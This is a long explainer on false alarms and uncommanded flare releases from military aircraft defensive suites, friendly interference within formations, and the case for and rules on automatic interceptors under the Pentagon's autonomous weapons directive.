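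The quoted passages do not give a cause for the release. For the Chinook, the U.S. Army manual lists pulled firing-current breakers among the conditions that prevent a release. The Navy report does not identify which breakers the CH-53E's crew had pulled. If firing current was still reaching the dispensers, a wiring or sequencer fault could have set off the flares. If the programmer had no power, a software error is unlikely to have caused the release, so this helicopter may have had a different fault from the one StrategyPage described.

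The events after landing are much clearer. The helicopter had started the mission with 60 flares. Another crew needed it for a combat mission the next day, so the squadron sent technicians to look for the fault before anyone had unloaded the flares. One technician assumed the dispensers were empty. He restored power and asked a second technician to arm the dispensers and a third to switch on the override that lets the dispensers work on the ground. When he pressed the firing switch, one flare shot out of each dispenser.

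The Navy blamed this second release on human error and haste. No automatic function was involved, but the ground crew were hurrying because of the earlier fault in flight. Alston wanted technicians to sign a statement, before each job, that they would check every dispenser for a loaded magazine.

A fault that is rare for each crew can still be common across an air force. Suppose a dispenser fires by itself once in 100,000 flight hours. A crew flying 300 hours a year would probably never see it happen, but 5,000 aircraft flying 300 hours each would log 1.5 million hours a year and have about 15 such releases. Flight testing cannot find a fault this rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that new software had brought the rate below one in 100,000 hours, the fleet would have to fly about 300,000 hours without an uncommanded release.

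Laboratory tests are the practical alternative because technicians can run thousands of inputs without flying. The 53rd Wing's *36th EWS IRCM Software* describes a tool that lets an Air Force squadron check the semi-automatic and automatic functions of the F-16's AN/ALE-47, including its mission data files, in ways that "were not previously possible". When the wing published this in 2020, the dispenser had been in service for two decades and the tool did not yet fully cover the HC-130J rescue aircraft.

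### Warners that stay silent

Every measure against false alarms carries the risk that the warner will miss a real missile. Askew writes in *'Smart' cable helps protect aircraft* that several U.S. Air Force aircraft came under fire near Baghdad in December 2003 and January 2004 and their warners gave no indication of it. Shoulder-fired missiles hit the C-17 and the C-5 near Baghdad in those months, but Askew does not say whether they were among the aircraft that got no warning.

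In response, an Air Force team developed an upgrade called the Smart Cable and built the first one by August 2004. In February 2005 the cable began to have power faults of its own. By then the Air Force thought well of it because none of the 400 aircraft carrying it had been hit. That record is weak evidence without a count of the missiles fired at those aircraft.

The Army had a similar experience with lasers in 2017. At the request of special operations commanders it was fitting helicopters with the Navy's version of LAIRCM, which uses two-colour infrared warners. DOT&E's *Army Integration of the Department of the Navy (DON) Large Aircraft Infrared* describes the sequence on the Apache:

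- Between August and October 2016 the Army tested the system on the aircraft and found it effective. It collected no reliability data and relied on a survey of pilots, who considered the system suitable.
- In March 2017 it fielded the system, and later sent newer software, release 2.5, to the Apaches in theatre. Warning sensors then failed repeatedly. Northrop Grumman, the manufacturer, traced the failures to a communication problem within the system.
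- Release 3.0 was supposed to cure the problem but failed its tests on the aircraft. The company planned to deliver release 3.1 in October 2017.

These Apaches were in combat, and The War Zone's *US Army Hits Setbacks Trying to Add New Infrared Countermeasures to Its* (2018) identifies the unit as a cavalry squadron fighting in northern Iraq. The Army gave its pilots a workaround for the failures, but the only warning of a failed sensor was visual, which DOT&E thought insufficient. A pilot looking outside could miss it and keep flying with one side of the helicopter unwatched.

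Installation on other helicopters went worse. On the Black Hawk, the mounts for the laser turrets failed structurally. On the Chinook, where flight tests began in July 2017, badly placed sensors made the system perform poorly. The Army halted both installations for a redesign.

A failed sensor raises no false alarms, so a unit that judges its missile warners only by their false alarm rate would count the Apache's sensor failures as an improvement. The unit also needs to check that the sensors work, and an audible warning of a failed sensor would have been inexpensive to add.

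### What needless releases have cost

The best-documented fire began on 15 May 2007, when an F-16 pilot deliberately released flares during a low pass over the Warren Grove range in New Jersey. He was below the range's 500-foot minimum height for flares. Air Combat Command's *New Jersey F-16 accident report released* (2007) attributes the fire to pilot error. It adds that the range control officer had not told the pilots that conditions that day ruled out flares at any height.

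The flares were still burning when they hit the ground, and they started a fire in dry, windy weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that week that the fire had forced the evacuation of around 2,500 homes. The magazine's account of the investigation said it burned more than 17,000 acres and destroyed four homes. The town of Barnegat was later repaid $83,464 for its firefighting, and other municipalities received more than $300,000 between them, according to a later report in the magazine. Those payments did not cover the homes.

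An automatic release at the same height would have carried the same risk. If air resistance is ignored, a flare that burns for four seconds and simply drops will fall about 78 metres (257 feet) before it goes out. A downward push from the dispenser would make it fall further. Flares released from a helicopter at 100 feet may therefore still be burning when they reach the ground after two and a half seconds.

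If dry woods and a strong wind make C, the cost of a needless release, a hundred times greater, L equals 100C instead of 10,000C. The probability of a real missile needed to justify releasing flares then rises from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent. With the assumed warner, the average alarm would reach that threshold only in heavy fighting.

Unburnt flares can also injure people on the ground. Occasionally a flare sticks in its tube and the aircraft has to land with it. Specially trained crews unload these aircraft. The Defence Science and Technology Group (2020), an Australian government agency, says that flares burn at up to 1,600°C and compares the danger to a powerful firecracker going off in someone's face. In Afghanistan in 2004, a member of a team clearing munitions from a battle area picked up a half-buried flare, which ignited and burned his face and forearms and a colleague's face.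 That flare may not have come from an aircraft.

Public test reports do not include the number of aircraft that have emptied their dispensers on false alarms. When a dispenser fault wastes flares, a crew that cuts the power to stop the releases also loses the use of the remaining flares.

The evidence that flares reveal an aircraft's position is indirect. During an exercise, an F-15 of the 104th Fighter Wing released flares by mistake about 5,000 feet above the ground in southern New Hampshire. The wing blamed pilot error and said the flares had burned out long before they could do harm. It also explained why such flares often seem to witnesses to "explode like fireworks in the air". If untrained people notice a release from that far away, an enemy searching the sky will too.

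A false alarm can also enter the records as an attack, which distorts later decisions. If mistaken reports outnumber real missiles two to one, as in the earlier example, intelligence staff will think missiles are three times as common as they are. Specialists could use that figure to justify a lower threshold, which would produce more false alarms and more mistaken reports.

### Why civil aircraft carry lasers

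In October 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency certified a missile protection system on a Bombardier Global 7500, a long-range business jet. Ryan (2026), in *Global 7500 Gets Missile Defense Certification*, reports that the system comes from the Israeli company BIRD Aerosystems and disrupts the missile's guidance with a directed infrared countermeasure. An earlier civil trial also used a laser, which Northrop Grumman began testing on a FedEx MD-10 cargo jet for the Department of Homeland Security in 2007.

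Ryan gives no reason for choosing a laser over flares, but the problems above suggest several. Flares released by mistake during take-off or landing could land on houses while still burning. An airport would also have to store explosive cartridges, train people to load them and find somewhere to park a jet with a flare stuck in its tube. A laser avoids all of this and would give civilian pilots fewer settings to manage.

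The BIRD system also uses radar to verify a threat. This should reduce false alarms, but it takes up some of the missile's flight time. CIRCM's designers chose instead to start the laser early.

The certificate shows that the installation meets European airworthiness rules, not that the system defeats missiles. Ryan adds that BIRD's parent company, Ondas, did not identify the operator, so the jet may belong to a government.

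### What to log

The most useful thing to record after a needless release is whether an alert came before the flares. An alert suggests that the missile warner caused the release. If there was no alert, the cause is more likely a dispenser fault or a crew member pressing the release button. The other entries help narrow the cause further.

| Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Time, place and height | Whether alarms cluster over one area, and whether flares may have landed alight |
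| Positions of the mode switch, warner switch, safety pin and breakers | Whether the suite could have released flares as designed |
| Whether anyone pressed a firing button | Human error |
| Whether anyone saw a missile or its smoke | Whether the alarm was real |
| Software and mission data file versions | Whether other aircraft with the same load have the same problem |
| Flares released, left and misfired | What protection remains, and whether ground crew face a stuck flare |
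| Status of each sensor | Whether a quiet warner is working |
| Friendly aircraft nearby | Whether one of them set off the alarm |

Units should list confirmed attacks, probable attacks and unexplained alarms separately in these records, so that guesses don't feed back into the estimate of how common missiles are.

### When to return to manual

One false alarm is a poor reason to give up automatic release, since a crew that releases countermeasures by hand may be too late against a missile from 2 km. Several in one flight are a better reason, because they rarely happen by chance. If a warner averages one false alarm every 10 hours, about 4 per cent of 3-hour flights will have two or more, and about 0.4 per cent will have three or more. Three alarms with no missile seen therefore suggest a fault in the warner or ground that is unusually difficult for it. They may also mean that someone is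 shooting, so the crew should leave the area before changing the mode.

The supply of flares gives a firmer limit:

flares left on leaving the area = flares now − (alarms per hour × hours remaining × flares per release)

Suppose a crew has 40 flares and an hour to go, and the suite releases six at a time. At four false alarms an hour, 16 flares will remain, enough for two responses to a real missile. At six an hour, only four will remain, too few for one full response, so the crew should switch to manual before the flares run out. On a Chinook with the software described earlier, the crew would have to choose MAN or turn the warner's switch off, because SEMI also released flares automatically.

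Manual is the better setting at low level over a town or dry woodland when missiles are very unlikely. A commander should also consider manual when a unit arrives in a new region with a software load written for the old one, at least until specialists have checked the load against local threats.

Switching to manual does not help when a dispenser fires without an alert, as on the CH-53E, whose panel was already on standby. The crew's safest course then is to keep away from people on the ground, land, and warn the technicians that live flares are aboard before anyone restores power. If a sensor fails, the crew should stay in automatic, because the remaining sensors can still trigger the flares, and post a lookout on the blind side.

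Returning to automatic release after a repair also requires evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that the false alarm rate is now below one in 10 hours, the unit needs about 30 flight hours without a false alarm, or ten 3-hour flights. It can fly these hours with the warner on and automatic release off, over the kind of ground where the false alarms began.

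## Keeping friendly aircraft from interfering with one another

Military aircraft often fly in formation, where one aircraft's flares, rockets or radio signals can disturb another's defensive suite. Electronic warfare texts often call this fratricide, even when nobody is hurt.

Fratricide more commonly means killing people on one's own side. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, investigated a case from 17 February 1991 in which an Apache battalion commander read the wrong grid coordinate from his navigation system and fired two missiles at American vehicles, killing two soldiers and wounding six. The word also covers shooting down friendly aircraft with air-defence missiles. In these cases a person or system selects a target and fires a weapon at it, whereas a defensive suite that reacts to a friendly aircraft's flares does not target anyone.

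"Friendly interference" is the clearer name for the second problem. The Association of Old Crows, a professional body for electronic warfare, defines electronic protection in its *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026) as guarding against both enemy attack and friendly interference.

### When a warner sees a friend's flares

A missile warner may detect a neighbouring helicopter's flares or rockets, and its software must then determine that they are not approaching. An optical warner does this mainly from how the light brightens, which is harder when both aircraft are turning.

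If the software gets it wrong, the second aircraft releases flares, a third may react to those, and the third's flares may set off the first again. Whether the chain dies out depends on the number of aircraft, n, and the chance, q, that one release sets off any particular neighbour. Each release causes q × (n − 1) further releases on average. If that number is below 1, the expected total, counting the original release, is:

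expected releases = 1 ÷ (1 − q × (n − 1))

| Chance of setting off a given neighbour | 2 aircraft | 4 aircraft | 8 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 10 | May continue until the flares run out |

Militaries do not publish q, so these percentages are assumptions. The formula also exaggerates the effect, because it lets an aircraft respond again immediately and treats distant neighbours like close ones. But it shows why a test with two helicopters may be a poor guide to how eight will behave. At 10 per cent, a pair is barely affected, while a formation of eight releases more than three times as many flares as it should.

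Such a chain could also mislead the crews. When two aircraft release flares seconds apart, the second release seems to confirm the first alarm, although the second aircraft may have reacted only to the first. Intelligence staff who count the two alarms as independent evidence of a missile would make the mistake described earlier of recording false alarms as attacks.

### The Apache tests of October 2016

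The Army examined this problem on the AH-64E Apache attack helicopter at Redstone Arsenal in Huntsville, Alabama, from 1 to 19 October 2016. The Apache carried the Navy's version of LAIRCM, linked to CMWS. According to DOT&E, simulators imitated the ultraviolet and infrared light of one missile at a time while testers recorded data on the jamming beam. Some trials included moving clutter or had parts of the system degraded. In others, the Apache or an accompanying helicopter (a "sister ship") used flares, guns and rockets, so that the Army could see whether these weapons made the missile warner or the jamming turret perform worse.

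By using a simulated missile, the testers could check for false alarms and also see whether a wingman's rockets might hide a real missile or draw the turret away from it. The turret follows its target with an infrared tracker, and flares are designed to attract infrared sensors. An aircraft flying alone has the same problem, because its own flares may be burning while the turret is keeping its laser on the missile. A turret jams one missile at a time, so it does not protect the aircraft while it follows a flare.

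Testers had already tried this from a tower in fiscal 2016. According to DOT&E, one test for the Army's special operations aviators examined whether the turret could keep tracking a simulated shoulder-fired missile when flares were present. Another examined whether the laser stayed on the true target when other sources could draw the tracker away. DOT&E's summaries give the purpose of both tests but no results.

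The published result of the Apache trials gives almost as little detail. DOT&E called the system "effective as integrated on the AH-64E" and put the details in a classified report in January 2017. That verdict suggests that friendly weapons did not cripple the system, but the published result does not include how often a wingman's rockets caused an alarm or whether flares ever pulled the laser off its target. The verdict also may not cover the last of the data, because DOT&E's account of the system ends the Apache's flight testing on 13 October, six days before the Huntsville trials finished.

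The October trials used software release 1.0. The Army later sent release 2.5 to Apaches in combat, after tests in January and February 2017. DOT&E describes those tests as covering cluttered environments and does not mention friendly weapons. Engineers may have replayed the October recordings through the new software, which would be an easy way to check it. Anyone approving a new release should ask whether they did, because a change that helps the warner against city lights could make it worse at recognising a wingman's flares.

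To be 95 per cent confident that q is below 10 per cent, testers need 29 friendly releases in a row without a false declaration. To be equally confident that it is below 2 per cent, they need about 150.

The Apache's sensors also alert pilots to gunfire and lasers, so friendly forces can trigger alerts in more ways. In February 2017 the Air Force tested the same type of sensor on a CV-22 tiltrotor using a rangefinder, a target designator and a missile-guidance laser. Friendly troops also use rangefinders and designators. DOT&E describes the gunfire and laser warnings as sounds and symbols for the pilots, so a mistaken warning would distract the crew but not release flares.

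### Radio interference from the Chinook's warner

The AN/ALQ-156, the Chinook's older radar warner, has to transmit, so it can both cause and receive interference. FAS also lists it on the EH-60A helicopter and three types of fixed-wing aircraft, which means several sets could be transmitting in the same area.

The U.S. Army manual warns that if a crew switches the set off for less than five minutes and then restarts it, the warm-up light may go out before the usual ten minutes, as if the set were ready. The crew must then keep the set in standby for at least a minute. Otherwise it may raise a false alarm and launch flares, or its transmitting frequency may wander and interfere with countermeasures sets on other aircraft.

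The set releases no flares automatically during its minute in standby. A Chinook leaving a landing zone at 60 metres per second would fly 3.6 km in that time, low and close to anyone who watched it land. A crew can avoid this by leaving the power on and using standby while the helicopter is on the ground.

The set handles most interference by itself. According to the U.S. Army, it shifts to a clear channel when it detects enemy jamming or signals from other countermeasures sets. This works as long as a clear channel remains, which becomes less likely as more aircraft join the formation.

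According to the U.S. Army manual, a caution light marked CM JAM can indicate either mutual interference from nearby sets or enemy jamming, and the crew cannot tell which from the light alone. A crew that suspects interference from a nearby aircraft can move away from it and see whether the light goes out, while a crew that suspects enemy jamming may want to leave the area.

A crowded spectrum can impair even receivers that transmit nothing. When the Chinook's radar warning receiver detects too many signals, from friendly or enemy radars, a voice announces "Threat detection degraded", and the crew switches to a terser mode until the voice reports that detection is restored. Equipment on a single helicopter can also interfere with itself, as the jitter in CIRCM's tracker on the Black Hawk shows.

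### Chaff on friendly radars

Chaff creates false echoes on any radar that detects it, friendly or enemy. GAO's 1998 report *Environmental Protection* found that chaff can affect safety by interfering with air traffic control radar, and that it can also disturb weather radar and friendly military radars. Interference with friendly military radars is worst when vehicles stir up chaff that has settled on the ground. Chaff may cause interference long after the aircraft that released it has left, whereas a flare stops being a problem once it burns out.

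GAO counted more than 37 million bundles of chaff in the Pentagon's 1998 inventories, about 77 per cent of them in the Air Force. It also noted reports that chaff had caused power cuts. The Army used little chaff in peacetime training.

Chaff mostly inconveniences people outside the formation, so better coordination between pilots does not help them. The Pentagon was instead making agreements with other federal agencies. Limits on where crews may release chaff protect air traffic but probably also reduce practice with real chaff.

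The case for releasing chaff automatically is much weaker near a busy airport, where a needless release could affect many other aircraft, than over a battlefield with no civil traffic.

### Flares that fall on friends

A flare or a piece of its cartridge can hit a following aircraft or troops below. Suppose two helicopters fly 200 metres apart at 60 metres per second, and air resistance stops the leader's flare almost at once. The second helicopter reaches the release point 3.3 seconds later. A flare that burns for about four seconds will still be alight, up to 54 metres below the leader's height. The second helicopter would pass over the flare if it were flying at or above the leader's height, but could hit it if it were flying lower. If the helicopters were more than 240 metres apart, the flare would burn out before the second one reached it.

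The accidental F-15 release described earlier happened while the fighter was intercepting another aircraft. The 104th Fighter Wing's reassurance about people on the ground does not cover that aircraft.

Under the U.S. Army's Chinook manual, crews may arm the flare dispenser and the AN/ALQ-156 together only where a launched flare will not cause injury or property damage. Crews often cannot follow this rule on operations, because they deliver troops where a missile attack is most likely, and those troops stand under the helicopter.

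No public accident or combat record attributes the loss of an aircraft to a friendly aircraft's flares, chaff or warner. This is somewhat reassuring, since many aircraft have carried these systems for decades. But investigators could easily miss the connection. If a wingman's flares caused an aircraft to empty its dispensers and a missile then hit it, the record would list the missile as the cause.

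### Remedies and their price

An aircraft's systems register when it fires its own weapons, so its software can ignore the warner's detections for a moment afterwards. Warships use the same idea for radio signals. The U.S. Navy's *Combat Systems Subsystems* describes equipment that receives a trigger from each of the ship's transmitters and produces a "blanking pulse" to stop the transmission from disturbing the countermeasures. The receiver loses little listening time when the transmissions are short. If a radar sent 1,000 pulses a second and each lasted a microsecond, the receiver would be blanked for 0.1% of the time.

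Flares and rockets burn for seconds, so ignoring them costs more. On the round figures used for timing, automatic flares can answer a missile fired from 1.25 km or further. If the software discards everything it sees for t seconds and the missile leaves just as that pause begins, the distance becomes:

closest launch the suite can answer = 500 × (2.5 + t) metres

| Length of pause | Software discards what it sees | Software keeps tracking but holds the flares |
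|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 km | 1.25 km |
| 1 second | 1.75 km | 1.25 km |
| 2 seconds | 2.25 km | 1.75 km |
| 4 seconds | 3.25 km | 2.75 km |

The last column applies only if the warner can still pick out the missile during the pause. In that case, a one-second pause adds no delay, because the warner needs that second to declare a missile anyway. A pause as long as a flare's burn adds a long delay whether or not the warner can pick out the missile.

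Software could instead ignore only warnings from the direction in which the aircraft has just fired. This keeps the sides and rear covered, but an attack helicopter fires towards the enemy, so a missile is also likely to come from the ignored direction.

Flying farther apart reduces interference without any software. Doubling the distance between aircraft cuts the light that reaches a neighbour's sensor to a quarter, or less if the air absorbs some of it. Spacing works better against falling flares than against rockets, because a warner that can detect a missile's motor several kilometres away will detect a wingman's rocket at any practical distance. A looser formation is also harder to keep together at night and takes longer to land its troops.

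The choice of flare pattern might help too. In November 2016 special operations aviators collected data for what DOT&E calls "smart dispensing", which selects the best pattern for the direction the missile is coming from. Such software might also avoid dispensing flares toward a wingman, although the pattern it chose instead might protect the aircraft less well.

Sharing data would help most when a neighbour fires weapons, because an aircraft has no other way to know about them. Each aircraft would send the time and position of its own releases, and the others would discard only the lights that matched. The message would have to arrive within about a second, before the receiving aircraft's warner declared a threat. The radio link could also reveal the formation or fail under jamming.

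A cruder rule, to ignore every alarm while a neighbour is releasing flares, would be dangerous. Under the earlier assumptions for heavy fighting, about 5 per cent of alarms are real, so about one in 20 of a neighbour's releases is a response to a real missile. A second missile is most likely at such a moment, and the rule would stop the rest of the formation from responding to it.

If every aircraft in a formation of four released flares whenever any one of them declared a missile, each would respond to four times as many false alarms and use, on average, about seven flares in a 3-hour flight instead of two. Requiring two aircraft to agree before any released flares would cut the false alarms sharply, but it would delay the response and fail when only one aircraft had a clear view.

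Existing projects offer parts of what aircraft need to coordinate their countermeasures. Scott (2022) describes a NATO project to write a standard set of messages, STANAG 4781, so that warners and countermeasures from different makers can work together on one aircraft. That would make it easier to exchange data between aircraft later, but the standard itself connects equipment within a single aircraft. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported on the AN/ALQ-211, an American suite for the Apache that detects, locates and jams enemy radars, and described the prospect of networking a force over the Army's "tactical internet". A radar's position stays useful for minutes, so that network could tolerate delays that would make a message about flares useless.

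Crews can also temporarily stop the suite from releasing countermeasures by itself. On Chinooks with the older M-130 dispenser, putting the AN/ALQ-156 in standby stops automatic release but still lets the crew fire by hand. The manual recommends this at landing and pick-up zones when an accidental launch is a danger. Setting the dispenser to SAFE, which the U.S. Army requires before landing, removes its power, so the crew cannot fire at all until someone arms it again.

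A formation can limit the gap in protection if its helicopters don't all hold their flares at once. Those over the troops hold theirs, while others circle where nobody is underneath and stay in automatic mode. The helicopters on the ground then depend on the circling crews to warn them, and a radio call takes up much of the time available to respond to a missile.

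## Deciding whether the suite may fire an interceptor

An interceptor is a small munition that flies out and destroys an incoming missile, whereas flares, chaff and laser jammers only mislead one. Militaries also call using one "hard kill" or kinetic self-protection. Interceptors are attractive because they work however the missile is guided, so they could stop missiles that flares or lasers cannot. Kevin Stamey, who runs the U.S. Air Force's programmes for tankers and transports, made this argument early in 2026 and called interceptors "a last line of protection" for when everything else has failed, according to The War Zone's *Mini Missiles Used To Shoot Down Incoming Missiles*.

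The step from flares to interceptors may look small in the cockpit because both could leave from the same equipment. BAE Systems' announcement *Next-generation countermeasures dispenser to provide advanced threat protection for aircraft* (2018) describes Smart D2, a dispenser that would hold flares, radio decoys and kinetic interceptors. Smart D2 builds on the AN/ALE-47, exchanges data with each cartridge, tracks each one's position and age, and can release a tailored mix against a particular threat. BAE Systems did not name an interceptor or report firing one. If such a dispenser entered service, a wiring fault or a mistake on the ground that now ejects a flare could launch an interceptor.

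### Programmes up to 2026

The Air Force Research Laboratory made its Miniature Self-Defense Munition project public in 2015. It wanted an agile missile about a metre long, a third the length of a Sidewinder, with a very cheap passive seeker. Raytheon and Lockheed Martin both worked on it, and Raytheon won a further contract in 2020 to develop a missile ready for flight tests. The War Zone reported that no concept had been shown publicly by early 2026.

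In 2018 the U.S. Navy asked companies for ideas to protect tankers and transports. Army Recognition reports that the system had to defeat four to ten incoming missiles and weigh under 2,300 pounds inside the aircraft or 850 to 2,890 pounds in external pods. That is heavy for a helicopter, which helps explain why the current programme concerns large aircraft.

In September 2025 the head of Air Mobility Command listed a conventional tanker with added defence systems among several options for the next tanker. From February 2026 the Air Force gave four firms contracts to study arming tankers against incoming threats, and by July it was finishing that research, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. It has also started a programme called Large Aircraft Survivability Systems. The magazine's *Air Force Wants to Arm Tanker, Cargo Aircraft with Active Defenses* puts the fiscal 2027 budget request at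 $68 million, with $50 million for sensors and $18 million for designing the processor and the weapons. The Air Force plans to spend about $508 million over five years.

None of these programmes had publicly fielded an interceptor by mid-2026. The budget documents describe processors that will identify the threat, work out which aircraft it is heading for and pick the best weapon. The published passages do not specify whether a crew member must consent to the launch.

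### What a false alarm would launch

A flare released by mistake burns out in about four seconds, but an interceptor launched by mistake keeps flying while its seeker searches for a target. The warner may mistake a wingman's rocket or flare for a threat, and the interceptor would then fly towards the wingman. This section assumes that an interceptor averages 300 metres per second. At that speed it reaches a helicopter 200 metres away in 0.7 seconds, which is less than the fastest response to a cockpit warning described earlier, 0.82 seconds.

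A second problem is that light from the interceptor's motor could trigger the suites on neighbouring aircraft. In the worst of the earlier examples for a formation of four, this kind of chain reaction turned one false alarm into an average of ten releases. With flares, that wastes money, but with interceptors it could bring down several aircraft in the formation.

An interceptor that finds no target falls to the ground. From 9,000 metres, ignoring air resistance, the fall would take 43 seconds, and an interceptor moving forward at an airliner's speed of 250 metres per second would land about 11 km further on. A self-destruct charge shortens the flight but leaves fragments. Intercepting a real missile also drops debris, but a missile decoyed by flares falls to the ground too, so only the interceptor's own debris is an added harm.

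An interceptor can be stopped after launch only if it has a radio link and a way to destroy it in flight. A crew can switch off a jamming laser instantly, and flares do not need to be stopped.

Needless launches also use up the few interceptors an aircraft carries. A suite that has four interceptors and fires at one false alarm an hour would run out after four hours on average, which may be shorter than a single tanker mission. The War Zone suggests that large aircraft could reload from inside the fuselage. Helicopters have less room to do so.

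### Tanks that already fire by themselves

Armies accepted automatic interceptors on vehicles years ago. Israeli Merkava tanks have used Rafael's Trophy system in combat since 2011. Its radar detects an incoming rocket or missile, and its computer calculates whether the weapon will hit the tank. If it will, a launcher fires a burst of small metal projectiles at it. A grenade travelling at 200 metres per second from 100 metres away arrives in half a second, which is too little time for the crew to approve the interception.

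The main danger is to soldiers walking beside the tank. The Soviet Drozd system of the 1980s fired rockets with fragmentation warheads, which endangered infantry nearby. Trophy's narrower burst reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, so commanders still have to keep troops at a distance or switch the system off when they are close.

Rafael tested a similar system for helicopters in 2012 and intercepted a rocket-propelled grenade. Such a close-range system fits a helicopter best because the burst travels only a short way. But a helicopter landing troops has people directly beneath it. Unlike a tank commander, who can warn nearby infantry in advance, the crew of an aircraft passing over a town cannot warn anyone. A missile-sized interceptor also extends the risk over kilometres instead of tens of metres.

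### Raising the threshold

An interceptor raises C, the cost of a needless response, in the earlier rule, C ÷ (C + L). C now depends mainly on the chance that a needless interceptor destroys something as valuable as the aircraft it protects, such as another aircraft. If that chance is 1 in 100 and losing the aircraft still counts as 10,000, C is 100, compared with 1 for a needless flare release.

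The last two columns below apply the earlier detection figures for missiles at 3 to 4 km to the same assumed warner. They use the same two missile rates, one missile every 200 flight hours in heavy fighting and one every 20,000 where missiles are rare.

| Response | C | Probability needed | Missiles answered, heavy fighting | Missiles answered, missiles rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flares | 1 | 0.01% | 87% or more | About 80% |
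| Interceptor, 1 in 100 chance of disaster | 100 | 1% | About 80% | Few or none |
| Interceptor, 1 in 10 chance | 1,000 | 9% | Under 45% | Few or none |
| Interceptor, disaster certain | 10,000 | 50% | Few or none | Few or none |

The 80 per cent figure comes from comparing warner settings in heavy fighting. Loosening the warner so that it catches 80 per cent of missiles instead of 70 per cent detects an average of 0.1 more missiles every 200 hours and adds about eight false alarms. Each extra alarm therefore has a 1.2 per cent chance of being real, just above the 1 per cent needed to justify firing an interceptor. Loosening it further, to 87 per cent, adds alarms with only a 0.16 per cent chance of being real, which is enough for flares but not for an interceptor.

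When missiles are rare, fewer than 0.1 per cent of alarms are real, even at the strictest setting in the data, which detects 45 per cent of missiles. Automatic firing of interceptors should therefore stay off on routine flights, but flares can stay on automatic. These figures come from raw detections in one 1997 experiment, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Using interceptors as a last line raises the threshold for firing them, as adding a laser did for flares. If the laser and flares defeat nine missiles in ten, L falls to 1,000, and for a 1 in 100 chance of disaster the probability needed to fire an interceptor rises from 1 to 9 per cent. Below that threshold, the suite still uses the laser and flares, which have their own lower thresholds.

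Evidence from a second sensor can let the suite engage missiles it would otherwise miss. When missiles are rare, the assumed warner, set to detect 80 per cent of them, raises 2,500 false alarms for each missile it detects. The second sensor would have to reject 249 of every 250 false alarms for 9 per cent of the remaining alarms to be real. In heavy fighting, rejecting three in five would be enough. A tracking radar is the obvious candidate, since an interceptor needs an accurate track anyway, but the check takes time.

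An interceptor may have that time to spare, because it does not have to draw the missile away as a flare does. Suppose it launches one second after a missile is fired from 2 km, when the missile is 1.5 km away. The two close at 800 metres per second and meet 1.9 seconds later, about 560 metres from the aircraft. If a crew member first takes 1.4 seconds to consent, they still meet 300 metres out, though a real interceptor needs some of this margin to turn and arm. If the missile is fired from 1 km, it would hit before the crew member consented, but an automatic launch could still work.

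The case for automatic firing is therefore weaker for interceptors than for flares, except at the shortest ranges, and weakest against the long-range missiles that worry tanker crews. In Sun and Tan's simulation, these missiles took about half a minute to arrive. That is long enough for a crew to check the radar picture and refuse to fire an interceptor, provided the suite detects the missile early.

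### The Pentagon's approval rules

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such a weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, the reviewers check that the design accounts for risks to anything other than the target.

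The Pentagon exempts four kinds of system from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend crewed platforms or staffed installations, by engaging objects, against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles by engaging objects
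- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects

The directive does not mention an aircraft's own flares or jammers. The placements below are inferences from its wording.

| Countermeasure | Likely position | What the position depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Flares and chaff, automatic | Probably outside the directive, since a decoy applies no force to the missile | Whether the Pentagon counts a dispenser as a weapon system |
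| Laser jammer, automatic | At most a weapon applying non-lethal, non-kinetic force to an object | Whether the laser only misleads the missile |
| Interceptor, crew consents to every shot | Semi-autonomous | The suite having no automatic mode at all |
| Interceptor, automatic, crewed aircraft | Supervised defence of a crewed platform | The crew being able to stop it |
| Interceptor, automatic, uncrewed aircraft | Supervised defence of a deployed uncrewed vehicle | A remote operator being able to stop it |

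The Pentagon applies its semi-autonomous exemption only to weapons with no autonomous mode. An interceptor suite with both semi-automatic and automatic settings therefore has to qualify under the exemption for supervised defence, even when it is switched to semi-automatic. The Chinook's SEMI setting released flares without crew action, so a reviewer should check what the software does in each mode rather than rely on the mode's name.

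Supervision is the hard condition to meet. The department requires that operators be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Against a missile fired from 2 km away, the crew would have at most 1.9 seconds to destroy an interceptor in flight, which is enough to press a button but hardly enough to judge whether the alarm was false. If the first interceptor can hit an airliner, a programme office would have a weak argument that the crew supervises by switching the system off before the aircraft reaches a crowded area, or by stopping a second launch. On an uncrewed aircraft, jamming the radio link would prevent any supervision.

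A programme exempt from senior review must still document why the exemption applies, both before formal development and before fielding. It also needs realistic testing and a legal review, and the weapon must stay within the area and time that commanders intend. Commanders need new approval for uses the exemption doesn't cover, such as firing interceptors at the soldier who launched the missile. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

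The exemption depends on what the weapon is meant to hit. A reviewer who has established that the interceptor targets missiles should also ask about its false alarm rate and about civil traffic, because the arithmetic above depends on how often it would fire at nothing, and over whom.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no replacement appears to have been published by early October. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions but keeping their structure. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the existing directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous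 weapons.

### Rules outside the United States

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses a similar definition without the exemptions. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), it covers weapons that, once activated, select and apply force to targets without further human intervention, using sensors to match heat, movement, shape or speed to a stored profile. An automatic interceptor fits that description closely. A laser jammer may fit too, depending on whether misleading a seeker counts as applying force.

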